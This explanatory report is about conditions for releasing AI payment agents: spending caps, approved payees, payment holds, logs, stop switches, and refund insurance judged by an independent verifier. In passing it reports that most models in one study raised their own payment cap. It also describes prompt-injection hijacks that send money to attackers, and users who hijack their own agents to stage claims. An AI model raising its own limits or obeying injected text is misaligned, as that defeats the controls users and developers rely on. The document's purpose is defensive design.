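With a $200 cap, refunding every victim would cost the developer an estimated 30 cents per user a month out of a $20 fee. With $5,000 at risk, it would cost $7.50, more than a third of the fee. A developer that had promised refunds would therefore have a strong reason to keep the cap low. If its contract instead left the losses with customers, a higher cap would cost it almost nothing and make the product more convenient.

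A promise of refunds is worth little if the developer also decides which claims are valid and holds all the evidence. The insurance proposal by Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon leaves the decision to an independent verifier. When a user files a claim, the provider has three days to hand over its records. The user wins if the records are missing or don't match the stored fingerprints. Wells Fargo's terms instead require the customer to produce the proof.

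The system's overall detection rate was 64% to 80%, but it did much better against hijacks. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests that includes banking tasks, it caught 399 of 427 successful attacks (93%). Those attacks have specific goals, such as sending money to the attacker, that are easy to check for in a log.

The system also finds breaches in some clean runs, 7.4% of them in the tests with fuller records, so the insurance would have to deter false claims. A user puts up a bond with each claim and loses it if the claim fails. If 7.4% of clean sessions would wrongly win a $200 payout, a user could make money by filing a claim after every session unless the bond were at least about $16. The bond would have to be higher if users learned which sessions the verifier is likely to misjudge. With a $16 bond, an honest victim would still have good reason to claim, since they would have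 about an 80% chance of winning $200 and a 20% chance of losing the bond.

A large attack would strain the system more. The system pays claims in the order that users file them, and when the deposit runs out, the remaining victims wait until the provider adds money. A $20,000 deposit would cover 100 victims, or two days of thefts in the first estimate. If the thief sent 100,000 invoices a day, the deposit would run out in about half an hour. Users could also plant text to hijack their own agents and then collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because an agent should keep its promises no matter who wrote the text, but the risk would make providers cautious about what they promise.

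### Conditions for release

Gong argues that the value of this kind of financial technology comes from expanding what people can safely delegate, not from giving agents as much freedom as possible. For the invoice assistant, that means deciding which payments it can make safely even when the model is wrong. The table lists conditions the assistant's developer could meet before admitting the first paying customer.

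| Condition | For the invoice assistant | Failure it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | At most $200 a day per user to new accounts, enforced by the payment service | A large loss from one hijack or mistake | Small thefts from many users |
| Approved payees | No other payments except to accounts the user has confirmed | Redirection to a stranger | Inflated or repeated bills from a real supplier |
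| Delay or reversal | A 24-hour hold on the first payment to any account | A fast attack that spreads before staff can react | Thefts that nobody notices within a day |
| Independent approval | A confirmation screen that takes its facts from the payment order and past payments, not from the model | A deceived model misdescribing the payment | Users who approve without looking |
| Logs | A year's record of account numbers, approvals and results | Thefts that come to light late, and disputes over what happened | Thefts that nobody searches for |
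| Stop switch | One for each user, and an automatic pause for the whole service | An attack that is still spreading | Payments that have already gone |
| Compensation | Refunds from money set aside in advance, with an outsider deciding disputed claims | Losses falling on users, and the temptation to release too early | Staged claims, and attacks larger than the reserve |

The $200 cap in the table applies only to new accounts, because applying it to every payment would make the assistant useless for most business invoices. A $2,000 bill from a new supplier would go to the user for approval. Customers who find that too slow could ask for a higher cap, and the developer could agree once it had set aside enough money to cover the larger loss.

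The cap, the payee list and the delay should come first because they work against attacks that nobody has discovered yet, whereas logs and a manual stop switch help only after someone suspects a problem. The developer should also try to defeat each control before release, for example by testing whether the assistant can raise its own cap, as most models did in the study by Breckenridge and colleagues.

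A developer can sometimes release a payment agent that doesn't meet every condition, but it has to compensate with stricter limits. Cryptocurrency transfers can't be reversed, so an assistant that makes them needs a longer hold before sending and a lower payment cap. A developer that can't search its assistant's logs every day should admit fewer users.

The reserve limits how many users the developer can admit. With $200,000 set aside, the developer could admit 1,000 users and refund them all even if one attack emptied every $200 allowance on the same day. To admit 10,000, it would need a $2 million reserve, a $20 allowance per user, or a service-wide limit that stops payments to new accounts once they reach $200,000 in a day.
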